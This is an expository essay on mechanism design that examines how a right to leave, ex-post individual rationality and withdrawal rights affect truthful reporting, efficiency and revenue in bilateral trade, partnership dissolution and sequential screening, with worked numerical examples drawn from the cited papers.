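*The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) states the general version of this fix for trade between a buyer and a seller. Suppose that, for every pair of values, both sides gain on average over the coin tosses and the mechanism pays out no more than it takes in. For a given pair of reports, let x be the probability of trade, P the buyer's average payment and S the average amount the seller receives. If the trade happens, the converted mechanism charges the buyer P/x and pays the seller S/x. If it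 doesn't, no money changes hands.

To see that nobody regrets taking part, let b be the buyer's value and s the seller's. Each side gains on average, so P is at most b·x and S is at least s·x. The mechanism does not lose money, so S is at most P. Dividing by x gives

s ≤ S/x ≤ P/x ≤ b.

So the buyer never pays more than his value, and the seller never receives less than hers. If x is zero, the same inequalities imply that both payments are zero. For example, suppose a buyer with value 9 and a seller with value 0 trade with probability 0.7, and on average the buyer pays 3.3 and the seller receives 3. After the conversion, the buyer pays about 4.71 when they trade and the seller receives about 4.29.

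The conversion doesn't change the chance of trade or anyone's average payment. Truthful reporting is therefore still best for players who care only about averages and can afford the larger, rarer payments.

### Lying first and leaving afterwards

So far, we have compared what an honest player gets with what she would get by staying out. An actual right to leave also helps dishonest players, who can misreport and then refuse any result that turns out badly.

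Suppose a buyer values a good at either 10 or 4. If he reports 10, the seller tosses a coin and sells him the good for either 0 or 9. If he reports 4, he gets nothing and pays nothing. An honest buyer gains 10 or 1 if his value is 10, and 0 if his value is 4, so he never regrets taking part. Neither type gains by lying. A buyer with value 4 who reports 10 gains 4 half the time and loses 5 half the time, an average loss of 0.5. The mechanism is therefore truthful and ex-post individually rational in both senses.

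If the buyer can refuse after the coin toss, he will report 10 when his value is 4, then take the good if the price is 0 and walk away if it is 9. He gains 2 on average, compared with nothing if he reports honestly. If the two values are equally likely, the seller gives the good away a quarter of the time to a buyer who was supposed to get nothing.

Galavotti, Muto and Oyama (2008), in *On Efficient Partnership Dissolution under Ex Post Individual Rationality*, explain the difference. Ex-post individual rationality restricts only what happens when everyone tells the truth, whereas a right to quit also applies after a lie. It therefore changes the incentive constraint. For a bidder with value v₁, let w₁(z, v₂) be her payoff if she reports z and the other bidder truthfully reports v₂. If she has a right to leave and an outside option of zero, honesty is best when

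E[u₁(v₁, v₂) | v₁] ≥ E[max{w₁(z, v₂), 0} | v₁] for every v₁ and every report z.

The usual constraint has w₁(z, v₂) on the right-hand side without the "max". When z equals v₁, the formula requires that an honest bidder gain nothing from being able to leave, which is the ex-post participation constraint. The condition for a right to leave is therefore stronger than the ex-post constraint.

The seller in the example can solve her problem by always charging 4.5 instead of tossing a coin to choose between 0 and 9. A buyer with value 4 then has no reason to report 10. But removing the coin isn't always enough, because another player's unknown type can have the same effect as the coin.

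Galavotti and colleagues study two partners who own equal shares of a company and want the one who values it more to buy the other out. Each partner values the company between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and reports a value to the mechanism. If h is the higher report and l the lower, the mechanism sets a price of h − (h² − l²)/2 for the whole company, and the buyer pays half of it for the other's share. The price always lies between the two reports, so a partner who reports honestly never regrets taking part.

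A partner who values the company at 0.25 expects to gain about 0.073 by being honest. If she reports 0.5 instead, she sells at a higher price whenever the other partner's value is above 0.5. For example, if the other's value is 0.8, the price is 0.605 instead of 0.511. But if the other's value is below 0.5, she has to buy at a price of at least 0.375, which is more than the company is worth to her. If she can't leave, her expected gain from lying is only 0.042. If she can refuse to buy, it rises to 0.083, which is more than she gains by being honest, so she lies.

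The mechanism still works in some partnerships when partners have a right to leave. In one version of the model, a partner's value is her own type minus γ times the other's type. This can happen when the partners want opposite things from the company, so that good news for one is bad news for the other. With a right to leave, the mechanism works for uniformly distributed types if γ is at least 1/2, and for any distribution if γ is at least 1.

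At γ = 1 the price is always zero, and a partner who wins by overstating her type gets a company that has negative value to her. If she then leaves, she still owns half of it, whereas an honest report would have left her with no share. Galavotti and colleagues show that their mechanism fails when γ is small, but they don't show that every other mechanism would fail too.

### Correlated secrets

Side bets on correlated signals can let a seller extract a buyer's whole surplus, but they stop working when the loser can walk away. Compte and Jehiel (2009), in *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design*, prove a similar result for bargaining. Two or more parties can share a pie of known size, and each privately knows what it would get elsewhere. Each has a veto that guarantees it at least this outside option whatever happens, and no outsider subsidises the parties afterwards. As long as private information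 is dispersed, some inefficiency is unavoidable, however the outside options are correlated.

To see how a veto can prevent an efficient agreement, suppose two parties can share 100 if they agree. Each has an outside option of 10 or 60, with equal odds, and there is a 90 per cent chance that their options match. They should agree unless both have 60. If they agree, a party with 60 must receive at least 60, which leaves at most 40 for the other, and two parties with 10 split the 100 equally.

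A party with 10 that tells the truth expects 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 40 = 49. If it claims to have 60, it gets 60 when the other party has 10 and falls back on its own 10 when the other has 60, so it expects 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55. An unequal split would make lying even more attractive to whichever party got less.

Under a binding contract, a side bet removes the temptation to lie. Any party that claims 60 receives 1 from an outsider if the other party also claims 60, and pays the outsider 9 if the other party doesn't. A party that has 60 breaks even on average, and so does the outsider. A party with 10 that claims 60 expects to lose 8 on the bet, which reduces its expected payoff from 55 to 47, so it is better off telling the truth.

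But an honest party that has 60 and loses the bet is left with 51, and if it has a veto it will leave. The outsider therefore can't collect the 9, and Compte and Jehiel's model also rules out the payment of 1. To keep the parties honest without a bet, talks have to fail at least one time in seven when the outside options differ. In this example the loss is only about 1 per cent of the total gain. With only two possible outside options, there may be no loss, because honesty is already best if the chance that the other party has the same outside option is 75 per cent or less. The theorem shows that some loss is unavoidable when private information is dispersed.

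*Conflict with Quitting Rights* uses a similar argument to explain why people go to court when they could settle for free. Two parties dispute who owns an object, and only one has private information. Each party's payoff from a lawsuit depends on what the uninformed party believes by then. If either can quit the talks at any stage, no budget-balanced settlement can guarantee both parties what they would get from a lawsuit.

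### Refusing a price without knowing everything

Françoise Forges calls a mechanism "veto-incentive compatible" if no player gains by misreporting and then refusing the terms. Her *Ex Post Individually Rational Trading Mechanisms* (1998) studies a trading game between one seller and several buyers, in which the players can communicate before they trade. The game extends the sealed-bid double auction, where each side submits a price without seeing the other's. A class of its equilibria, which she calls self-fulfilling, is equivalent to the veto-incentive compatible mechanisms.

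Ordinary bargaining also meets the condition. Gerardi and colleagues prove this for any procedure in which at most one side makes an offer in each round, since the other side can always say no.

However, a trader who refuses a price may know less than "everything", and this matters when one person's information affects what the good is worth to someone else. In an example from Shimer and Werning, an asset is worth either 0 or 1 to the seller, with equal odds, and γ more to the buyer. Neither knows which, but each has a forecast that is right with probability α. If γ is 0.5 and α is 0.75, a buyer with a pessimistic forecast values the asset at 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, and a seller with an optimistic forecast also values it at 0.75. These are the buyer's lowest valuation and the seller's highest, so both are always willing to trade at a fixed price of 0.75.

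If both forecasts are pessimistic, the asset is worth only 0.6 to the buyer on average, and he would refuse to pay 0.75 if he knew the seller's forecast. With a fixed price, he does not learn it. If the mechanism had to reveal each trader's report before the trade, the best mechanism would have them trade 88 per cent of the time. The fixed price is thus compatible with each trader's right to walk away, although a buyer who later learned both forecasts would sometimes regret the trade.

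Gerardi and colleagues think that in most markets a buyer can refuse a price at which he expects to lose, but can often do little if he discovers after the purchase that the good is worth less than he paid. Veto-incentive compatibility is therefore more lenient than ex-post individual rationality about what a buyer learns later, and stricter about lies. Shimer and Werning show that revealing the reports loses nothing when each trader's value depends only on her own information.

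### Rules that pass

When each player's value depends only on her own information, a right to leave gives players no reason to lie if telling the truth is best whatever the others report, an honest player never ends up below her outside option, and the reports determine the outcome with no randomness. Whatever the others report, a player who lies and stays gets no more than she would by being honest, because truth is best. If she lies and leaves, she gets her outside option, which is also no more than she would get by being honest.

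A posted price is the simplest example, because the buyer takes the good or leaves it. Even a random posted price passes if the seller draws it before anyone reports and offers it to everybody. The example with prices of 0 and 9 failed because only buyers who reported 10 could get the price of 0. Babaioff and colleagues cite earlier proofs that posted prices, fixed or random, are the only mechanisms for trade between two people in which telling the truth is always best, both gain and the seller receives everything the buyer pays.

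The second-price auction also satisfies ex-post individual rationality. So does the first-price auction, though for a different reason, since its bidders don't bid their values. A first-price bidder knows what she will pay if she wins, so the right to refuse helps her only if she bid above her value, which she had no reason to do. All this assumes that her value doesn't change between bidding and paying. The all-pay auction and the auction with an entry fee violate the condition because losers would rather walk away than pay.

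The second-price auction and the Clarke tax are both Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanisms. In their standard form, these give each player a payoff of T − T′, where T is the greatest total value when she takes part and T′ is the greatest total value for the others without her.

Her payoff, T − T′, can't be negative if no outcome has negative value for her. The group can choose the outcome that the others would have chosen without her, and she then adds zero or more to the total, so T is at least T′. In the second-price auction, each bidder either gets the item or gets nothing, so the condition holds. The condition fails for the footbridge because Carol would rather not have it. For her, T is 15 and T′ is 35, so she ends up with −20.

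### Whether the right rules out insurance

Taken literally, a right to leave once everything is known would abolish insurance, because owners who had no fire would reclaim their premiums. The conversion that Babaioff and colleagues describe can't prevent this. It would charge the premium only after a fire, when the owner would pay 100,000 and receive 100,000. Owners would never regret that contract, but it wouldn't insure them against anything.

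One answer is to give players the right to leave when they see the terms, as Gerardi and colleagues do. The owner sees the premium before she knows whether her house will burn, and she can decline it.

A homeowner can have a right to cancel her insurance partway through the year. If she paid 1,000 for the year and gets 500 back when she leaves after six months, the insurer keeps 500 for the risk it has already covered. This works as long as most people who cancel haven't learned that their houses are unusually safe. The insurer can't have the same right after a fire, so the right has to be one-sided, as it often is in employment.

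But this answer makes it harder to object to other gambles. The seller whose price was 2 or 12 depending on a signal could also say that her buyer had been free to decline the terms. A defender of the right to leave can reply that the fire policy reduces a risk instead of creating one. On this view, the ex-post test should apply to losses that a mechanism creates, and insurance is an exception because someone bears the loss from a fire with or without a policy.

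### Possibilities that nobody mentioned at the start

A player can rule out regretting that she took part only for outcomes she can imagine. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, study groups in which some people haven't thought of possibilities that matter. In one example, a builder knows that digging near a railway station may turn up an unexploded bomb from the Second World War, which would delay construction. The client has never considered this, so she can't ask about it, and the builder may prefer not to bring it up.

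In their mechanism, everyone first reports costs or values as they currently understand them. A mediator tells everyone about any new possibilities in the reports, and people may revise their reports. This repeats until nobody has anything to add, and the mediator then chooses the most efficient outcome. The payments resemble the Clarke tax, except that if one person alone brought the group to its final level of awareness, she gets a reward, to which the others contribute.

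Pram and Schipper find that this mechanism satisfies the ex-post participation constraint only for outcomes that a player anticipated when she joined. She may join willingly, then discover that others have thought of things she hadn't, and regret joining because she must help pay for their reward. Someone who suspects in advance that she is missing something may refuse to join at all. A real right to leave would protect her better than a constraint the designer checked at the start, but it would also remove the money for the reward.

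Pram and Schipper propose a version for procurement in which the buyer pays the reward. Suppose three builders bid 100, 105 and 120, and the third mentions the bomb. They then revise their bids to 130, 118 and 125. The second builder wins and receives the second-lowest bid, 125, and the third gets a reward for the warning. Pram and Schipper prove that no seller ever regrets taking part in this auction. The buyer has no such guarantee. She had expected to pay 105, and if the building is worth only 120 to her, she would now prefer to leave.

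## What the right to leave costs in trade under private information

In Pram and Schipper's procurement auction, the builders never take a loss because the buyer has no guarantee against one. When both sides of a sale can refuse, neither can bear the risk for the other, and some sales that would benefit both don't happen. Economists have measured the benefits lost this way most exactly for trade between one buyer and one seller.

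As in earlier examples, the seller's value s and the buyer's value b are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A sale creates a gain of b − s. If the item changes hands whenever b exceeds s, the expected gain is 1/6, the most any rules can achieve.

### Why efficient trade needs outside money

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no mechanism for such a sale can be efficient, incentive compatible and interim individually rational without outside money. In the proof, they calculate how much each trader must receive to tell the truth.

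Under efficient trade, a buyer with value b gets the item with probability b. A buyer with value 0.51 could report 0.5 and expect 0.01 × 0.5 more than a buyer whose value is 0.5, so an honest report must give him at least that much more. A buyer with value 0.5 could likewise report 0.51, so the difference between their payoffs can be at most 0.01 × 0.51. As the two values move closer together, the lower and upper limits on the difference per unit of value meet, so the buyer's expected payoff must rise with b at a rate equal to his chance of getting the item. Since that chance is b, a buyer with value b expects b²/2 more than a buyer with value 0.

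The same argument applies to the seller, starting from the highest value and working down. A seller with value s sells with probability 1 − s, so his expected payoff is (1 − s)²/2 higher than that of a seller with value 1.

A buyer with value 0 and a seller with value 1 must each expect a gain of at least zero, or they would stay away. Averaged over all values, the buyer and the seller must therefore each expect at least 1/6, or 1/3 in total. Trade creates only 1/6, so someone else has to supply the other 1/6.

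For other distributions, let F(t) be the chance that the seller's value is below t, and G(t) the chance that the buyer's is. If both values have the same range, the expected gain from trade is the integral of F(t)(1 − G(t)) over that range. Each trader must expect to receive at least this whole gain, so the subsidy must be at least as large as the gain.

The theorem covers every bargaining procedure, because the revelation principle turns any equilibrium into a truthful mechanism. It assumes that the buyer's and seller's ranges of values overlap and that every value within them is possible. Suppose instead that the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile sale, and neither side loses.

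### The best rules without a subsidy

The same accounting shows how much trade is possible without outside money. If a buyer with value b gets the item, every buyer with a higher value must expect a larger gain, since she could have reported b. Such buyers make up a share 1 − b, so on average the sale adds 1 − b to the gain the buyer must receive. Likewise, it adds s to the gain the seller must receive. A sale therefore creates a gain of b − s but requires the mechanism to leave the traders 1 − (b − s). The mechanism can break even only if the gap between the two values averages at least 1/2 over the sales that take place.

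The gap averages only 1/3 under efficient trade. Dropping the sales with the smallest gaps raises the average with the least loss of expected gain, and dropping every sale with a gap below 1/4 brings it to exactly 1/2. The chance of a sale then falls from 1/2 to 9/32, and the expected gain falls from 1/6 to 9/64, a loss of about 16 per cent.

The mechanism in Myerson and Satterthwaite's general proof charges the buyer even if she doesn't get the item. With b = 0.7 and s = 0.6, the values are too close for a sale, but she still pays about 0.17. The mechanism therefore satisfies interim individual rationality but not ex-post individual rationality.

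Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a simple double auction that achieves the same gains without such charges. Both traders name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, the item changes hands at the average price. In equilibrium the seller asks 2s/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2b/3 + 1/12, so they trade exactly when b exceeds s by at least 1/4. With s = 0.3 and b = 0.7, the seller asks 0.45, the buyer offers 0.55, and they trade at 0.50. With s = 0.4 and b = 0.6, the seller asks more than the buyer offers, and they miss a gain of 0.2.

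No trader loses by taking part in this auction. Sellers with values below 3/4 ask more than the item is worth to them, and those with higher values never sell, because no buyer offers more than 3/4. The argument for buyers is symmetric.

The auction also works when traders have a real right to leave. Being able to refuse the final price gives a buyer no reason to bid above her value to make a sale more likely. She would gain from such a bid only if the average of her bid and the seller's asking price were below her value, which means the seller asked for less than her value. Bidding her exact value would then have secured the same sale at a lower price.

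Thomas Gresik extended this beyond the uniform case in *Ex ante efficient, ex post individually rational trade* (1991). He showed that, under weak conditions, a designer can rearrange the payments in the best unsubsidised trading rule so that no trader ever loses, without giving up any further trade. The result also confirmed, for many distributions, a conjecture by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite that traders can reach these gains in a sealed-bid double auction if they talk beforehand. For auctions without such talk, Gresik's *Incentive-efficient equilibria of two-party sealed-bid bargaining games* (1996) gave conditions under which an equilibrium is ex-post individually rational and cannot be improved on.

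### What it costs to do without beliefs

In the double auction, each trader needs to know how the other's value is distributed and what strategy the other is using. A designer may instead want truthful reporting to be each trader's best choice whatever the other reports. If the seller must also receive everything the buyer pays, and either trader may withdraw once the price is known, the only mechanisms that meet these conditions are posted prices, fixed or random. *Optimal robust bilateral trade* (Čopič and Ponsatí, 2016) gives one of the proofs.

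One example gives every trader the same expected payoff as a randomly drawn posted price, though it doesn't look like one. If the buyer's report b is above the seller's report s, they trade at the midpoint of the two reports with probability b − s. A price drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has the same chance of landing between the two values, and when it does, its average is the midpoint. If the values are independent and uniform on [0, 1], the expected gain from trade is 1/12 under both rules.

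A fixed price of 1/2 does better. It produces a sale one time in four, with an average gap of 1/2 between the buyer's and seller's values, for an expected gain of 1/8.

| Requirements | Best rule | Expected gain | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, with an average subsidy of 1/6 | Trade whenever b is above s | 1/6 | 100% |
| No subsidy, interim participation, truth best on average | Trade if the gap is at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
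| The same, with ex-post participation | Double auction | 9/64 | 84% |
| The same, with truth best whatever the other reports | Posted price of 1/2 | 1/8 | 75% |

Requiring individual rationality ex post rather than interim does not reduce the gains from trade here. The share of possible gains achieved falls from 84 to 75 per cent because truth-telling must be optimal whatever the traders believe.

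How well posted prices do in general depends on how performance is measured. *(Almost) Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Blumrosen and Dobzinski, 2016) uses welfare, the value of the item to whoever ends up with it, and shows that a price equal to the seller's median value secures at least half of the best possible welfare. If the buyer's value is above the price, she rightly gets the item in the half of cases where the seller's value is below it. In the other half the seller keeps it, perhaps wrongly, but the welfare lost is at most the buyer's value, which is the welfare secured when she gets the item. If the buyer's value is below the price, there is no sale. That can be a mistake only when the seller's value is below the median, and the welfare lost is then less than the median. In the other half of cases, the seller keeps an item worth more than the median to him.

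According to Babaioff and colleagues, researchers have since raised the guaranteed share of welfare to about 74 per cent. However, no posted price can guarantee any fixed share of the gains from trade. Suppose, for example, that the buyer's value exceeds t with probability e^(−t), and the seller's is at most t with probability e^(t−19), for t from 0 to 19. Efficient trade yields an average gain of 20e^(−19), and every posted price yields less than a tenth of that. The welfare loss is negligible, though, because only about one buyer-seller pair in nine million should trade.

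Babaioff and colleagues also study belief-free rules under which the buyer may pay more than the seller receives, with the difference lost to both. This never helps without coin tosses, but with them the traders' gains can be arbitrarily many times larger than under the best posted price, even after subtracting the lost money. The buyer and the seller can then face different prices, which lets the mechanism arrange sales in several separate price ranges. These rules still don't guarantee the traders any fixed share of the full gains. They can also pass the ex-post test, since the conversion described earlier moves all payments to the cases where a sale takes place.

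### Who bears the cost of a subsidy

Efficient trade is easy to arrange if an outsider is willing to subsidize it. Whenever b is above s, the buyer pays s and the seller receives b. Each trader does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the other reports, and neither loses from the trade. The outsider pays b − s, which averages 1/6 but can be as much as 1. Le and colleagues point out that the designer essentially has to use this scheme if truthful reporting must always be best and the traders may leave ex post.

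If the traders commit once they know their own values, the outsider can limit how much he might lose. Le and colleagues add a charge for each trader: the buyer also pays max(1/2 − s, 0) − 1/8, and the seller also pays max(b − 1/2, 0) − 1/8. Neither trader can affect their own charge, so reporting their true value remains best. The 1/8 refund makes each charge average zero, so both still want to take part.

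With s = 0.2 and b = 0.9, the buyer now pays 0.375 and the seller receives 0.625, so the outsider pays 0.25 instead of 0.7. He still pays 1/6 on average, but never more than 1/4, and Le and colleagues prove that no efficient mechanism of this kind can guarantee a lower limit. However, the buyer may have to pay without getting the item. If s = 0.2 and b = 0.1, she pays 0.175. An ex-post right to leave would therefore keep the outsider's average payment at 1/6 but raise his largest possible payment from 1/4 to 1.

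The limit of 1/4 is also the gain per buyer in a market with very many buyers and sellers of the same kind. The competitive price there is 1/2, and buyers with values above it trade with sellers with values below it. The limit equals the gain per buyer in the large market for other distributions too, and this determines what is possible when the traders commit before they know even their own values.

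Each trader is then willing to pay an extra charge equal to his whole expected gain, here 1/6. The outsider now always collects at least 1/12. If he returns 1/24 to each trader, the rules become simple. When there is a sale, the buyer pays s and the seller receives b. Whether or not there is a sale, the buyer also pays the amount, if any, by which s is below 1/2, and the seller pays the amount, if any, by which b is above 1/2. Every worthwhile sale takes place, each trader always does best by reporting truthfully, the outsider never pays anything, and each trader expects to gain 1/24.

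Le and colleagues show that, with one buyer and one seller, such trade is possible exactly when twice the expected gain is at least the gain per buyer in the large market. In the uniform case these are 1/3 and 1/4, so the condition holds. It also holds whenever the buyer's average value is at least the seller's. Jagadeesan and Tordjman had already shown in 2025 that such trade is possible if the buyer's median value is at least the seller's.

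The condition can fail when worthwhile sales are rare. Suppose the buyer's value is close to 1 with probability q and otherwise close to 0, while the seller's is close to 0 with probability q and otherwise close to 1. The expected gain from trade is about q² and the gain per buyer in the large market is about q, so the condition holds only if q is at least about 1/2. If reporting truthfully only has to be the best choice on average, the expected-externality mechanism works without this condition.

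This depends on the buyer committing before she learns her value. In the uniform case, a buyer who learns that her value is below 1/2 can no longer gain, because the extra payment is always at least as large as her gain from a sale. Half of all buyers would therefore leave at that point if they could.

### When one trader's information matters to the other

With private values, the ex-post test did not reduce the traders' gains, but it can eliminate them when the seller knows something that affects the buyer's value. *Interdependent Bilateral Trade* (Dobzinski, Eden and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which only the seller knows the item's quality x, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the item is worth 10x to the buyer and x + 0.01 to the seller, so a sale is almost always efficient.

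At quality 0, the buyer would pay nothing and the seller wants at least 0.01, so an ex-post individually rational mechanism can't arrange a sale. A seller with a better item values it more, so incentive compatibility implies that he sells no more often than a seller with a worse one. The chance of a sale is therefore zero at every quality.

A price of 1.01 works well under the interim test. The seller always accepts, and the buyer, who knows only the distribution of x, expects an item worth 5 and loses only when x is below 0.101. The buyer has no private information, so the seller's incentives are the same under either form of truthfulness, and the whole loss comes from applying the ex-post test to the buyer.

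The example assumes that the seller's report is the mechanism's only information about quality. If the buyer could inspect the item after delivery and return it, the seller would still accept a price of 1.01, and the buyer would keep the item whenever x was at least 0.101. Trade would then realize about 99 per cent of the possible value.

Sometimes even the interim test rules out trade. Suppose an item is worth x² to the seller and 2x² to the buyer, where x is drawn uniformly from [0, 1] and only the seller knows it. At a price of p, only sellers who value the item at p or less accept. Their items are worth at most 2p/3 to the buyer on average, so she refuses at every price. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that no other mechanism does better, so adding the ex-post test loses no trade in this case.

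### Partners who might buy or sell

A seller gains by overstating his value and a buyer by understating hers, but partners who own a company together don't know in advance which of them will buy and which will sell. Galavotti and colleagues cite a 1987 theorem by Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer that equal partners with private values can always transfer the company to the one who values it most, with no outside money and with interim participation, meaning that each partner is willing to take part when they know only their own value.

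The accounting from the sale also shows how unequal the partners' shares can be. Take two partners whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, one of whom owns a share α. Truth-telling and participation require that this partner expect at least 1/6 + α²/2, and the other at least 1/6 + (1 − α)²/2. The company is worth 2/3 on average to whoever values it more, which is enough to cover both amounts if neither partner owns more than about 79 per cent. With α = 1, the partners become a seller and a buyer, and the shortfall is 1/6, as in the sale.

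When partners own equal shares, they can again be given the right to leave after the outcome is known without losing efficiency. Under the expected-externality mechanism, however, a partner can end up worse off than if she had left. If the partners' values are 0.50 and 0.51, the first gives up a half share worth 0.25 to her and receives about 0.005. Under the pricing rule of Galavotti and colleagues, she receives about 0.2525. They prove that a rule of this kind works for any number of equal partners and any common distribution of types, provided that information that raises one partner's value does not raise the others'.

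When one partner's good news also raises the value to the others, winning suggests that the others had bad news, and dissolving the partnership efficiently is impossible for some distributions even under the interim test. A real right to quit is also more demanding, as in the example where a partner overstated her value of 0.25 and then refused to buy.

Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, find that efficient trade is possible for some distributions of values if each person owns one of two assets that are worth more together. Suppose two people each own one shoe of a pair, and a single shoe is worthless. The person who values the pair more can take the pair and pay the other person's value for it. Neither person loses, each does best by reporting their value truthfully, and the payment leaves a surplus. If one person owns both shoes, this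 is an ordinary sale, where efficient trade is impossible.

The pattern reverses for assets that are worth less together than separately. This is partly because the model allows two assets to be worth less than one of them alone, as with patents that carry maintenance fees, so an owner of both may be glad to give one up.

### Markets with many traders

*Efficient Bilateral Trade* reports that the impossibility extends to symmetric markets with many traders, although trade becomes almost efficient as the number of traders grows. With uniform values, the average subsidy needed for fully efficient trade approaches 1/4, according to Le and colleagues, while the gains from trade grow in proportion to the market. With 100 buyers and 100 sellers, the gains are about 25. If the traders commit at the interim stage, the outsider who funds the subsidy can limit his worst loss to about 0.26. If they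 may leave ex post, his worst loss is 100, which occurs when every buyer's value is 1 and every seller's is 0.

The alternative is to accept a slightly inefficient market that needs no subsidy. In the buyer's-bid double auction with m buyers and m sellers, everyone submits a price, and the market price is the (m + 1)th lowest of the 2m submissions. Suppose two sellers ask 0.2 and 0.6, and two buyers bid 0.5 and 0.9. The third-lowest submission is 0.6, so the buyer who bid 0.9 pays 0.6 to the seller who asked 0.2, and the others pay nothing. A seller who trades never sets the price, so he does best to ask his true value. A buyer may set it, so she bids a little less than her true value, and some worthwhile trades don't happen.

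*Optimality versus Practicality in Market Design* (Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis, 2013) compares this auction with a fully efficient mechanism for traders whose values are correlated. The efficient mechanism uses the correlation much as the lottery with payments of 2 and 12 did, and balances its budget only on average. In the paper's numerical example, values vary around a common level with a standard deviation of 1.

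| Traders on each side | Expected gains, efficient mechanism | Expected gains, double auction | Share lost in the double auction | Loss of a buyer who gets nothing, efficient mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.327 | 1.222 | 7.9% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2.901 | 2.854 | 1.6% | 0.40 |
| 8 | 6.081 | 6.065 | 0.26% | 0.32 |
| 16 | 12.460 | 12.452 | 0.06% | 0.27 |

A buyer who gets nothing pays nothing in the double auction but still pays in the efficient mechanism. On average, half the buyers get nothing, whatever the size of the market. With 16 traders on each side, each of these buyers loses 34 times as much as the whole market gains from switching to the efficient mechanism. For some other distributions, the efficient mechanism can prevent this loss because it has enough surplus to return to the buyers.

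The efficient mechanism may also need a large reserve to cover deficits. With 16 traders on each side, its worst possible deficit is 16.2, which exceeds the expected gains, although deficits of that size are very unlikely. The double auction never runs a deficit. Satterthwaite and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that, when values are independent, no mechanism with interim participation and a budget that balances on average approaches full efficiency faster than the double auction in every such market.

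## What the right to leave costs when buyers learn their value after signing

Traders in a double auction know what the item is worth to them before they name a price, but someone who orders a coat online finds out only when it arrives. For traders with uniform private values, moving from the interim to the ex-post test caused no loss. When a buyer signs before learning his value, however, the ex-post test can halve the seller's revenue.

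Suppose the coat costs the seller nothing, and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Neither side knows this value when they sign. If the contract is binding, the seller charges 1/2 in advance and always delivers. The buyer breaks even on average, and the seller collects the whole expected surplus of 1/2, although half of all buyers end up with a coat worth less than they paid.

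If the buyer may send the coat back for a full refund, he keeps it only when it is worth at least its price. At a price of p, the seller earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 1/2. Her revenue falls to 1/4 and the buyer gains 1/8. The remaining 1/8 is lost, because half the coats go back to a seller who has no use for them.

David Sappington observed this general pattern in 1983, as Krähmer and Strausz (2011) recount in *The Benefits of Sequential Screening*. When private information arrives after signing and its owner can't be made to take a loss, the best contract is the same as if the owner had known everything from the start.

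### Buyers who know a little before they sign

In 2000, Pascal Courty and Hao Li studied sequential screening, the problem of how a seller can exploit buyers' early information about their own values. Each buyer knows the odds of his possible values when he signs and learns the actual value afterwards. The seller offers a choice of option contracts, each with an advance fee and a later price at which the buyer may take the good.

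In an example based on one in *Optimal Sales Contracts with Withdrawal Rights* (Krähmer and Strausz, 2014), a coat costs the seller 1/4, and two kinds of buyer are equally common. A doubtful buyer's value for the coat is uniform between 0 and 1. A hopeful buyer has two possible uses for it, each with a value drawn in the same way, and will choose the better one. His value averages 2/3, compared with 1/2 for the doubtful buyer. The seller can't tell them apart.

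If contracts bind, she does best to offer these two:

| Meant for | Advance fee | Later price | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful buyers | 0.339 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| Doubtful buyers | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 |

The hopeful buyer's later price equals the seller's cost for the coat, so he buys it whenever it is worth more to him than it costs the seller. The doubtful buyer's later price is higher, which prevents some worthwhile sales but makes his contract less attractive to hopeful buyers.

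To see why the seller stops at 0.5, suppose she lowers the doubtful buyer's later price R by a cent. A doubtful buyer saves that cent with probability 1 − R, and the seller can recover this saving through the fee. A hopeful buyer who took this contract would save the cent with probability 1 − R², so his own contract has to leave him better off by the difference, R − R². The price cut also produces extra sales, each worth R − 1/4. The two effects balance when R − R² = R − 1/4, which gives R = 0.5.

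The fee of 0.125 is what the option to buy at 0.5 is worth to a doubtful buyer. The same option is worth 0.208 to a hopeful buyer, who would gain 0.083 by taking it, so his own contract must leave him at least that much. The seller earns 0.294 per customer on average. Both contracts fail the ex-post test because a buyer who turns out not to want the coat has still paid the fee.

### Why withdrawal leaves a single price

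Krähmer and Strausz add a right to withdraw once the buyer has learned his value, which makes an advance fee impossible. A buyer whose value equals the later price gains nothing from buying, so he would do better to withdraw and reclaim any fee he had paid.

The seller can still offer different contracts, as long as no fee is above zero. In the example, she could lower both fees by 0.339. Hopeful buyers would then pay no fee, and doubtful buyers would receive 0.214 for signing. Buyers would choose the same contracts and make the same purchases as before, but she would lose 0.044 per customer on average.

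She can always do at least as well by dropping the contract with the higher later price. Nobody chooses that contract unless the seller pays him enough to make up for the higher price, so it gives the buyer at least as much as the cheaper one would. It also prevents some worthwhile sales. She is therefore paying buyers to accept a contract that creates less value. The same argument removes every contract except the one with the lowest later price that covers her cost. (On contracts with a later price below cost, she loses money anyway.)

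This reasoning fails when contracts are binding, because the contract with the lowest later price then has the highest fee. Doubtful buyers would expect to lose 0.057 on the contract meant for hopeful buyers, so they would refuse it.

With only one contract left, the seller charges no fee and sets the most profitable price, about 0.651 in the example, which earns her 0.186. The outcome is the same as in a shop where customers try on a coat before paying.

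The 2011 version of the paper concludes that sequential screening is profitable in this model because a buyer who doesn't yet know his value accepts a contract that only has to be worth signing on average. Not knowing his value also makes it harder for him to lie profitably, which could be another source of the seller's profit. But withdrawal rights leave that advantage in place and remove only the looser participation constraint, and the seller's profit from screening disappears.

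The argument so far covers only option contracts, but a seller might also offer a chance of getting the coat. Krähmer and Strausz need a further condition to exclude this. Let Gᵢ(v) be the chance that a buyer of kind i has a value below v, and gⱼ(v) the density of values for kind j. For every pair of kinds, the ratio (1 − Gᵢ(v))/gⱼ(v) must fall as v rises. The condition holds whenever higher values are at least as likely as lower ones for every kind of buyer, as in the example.

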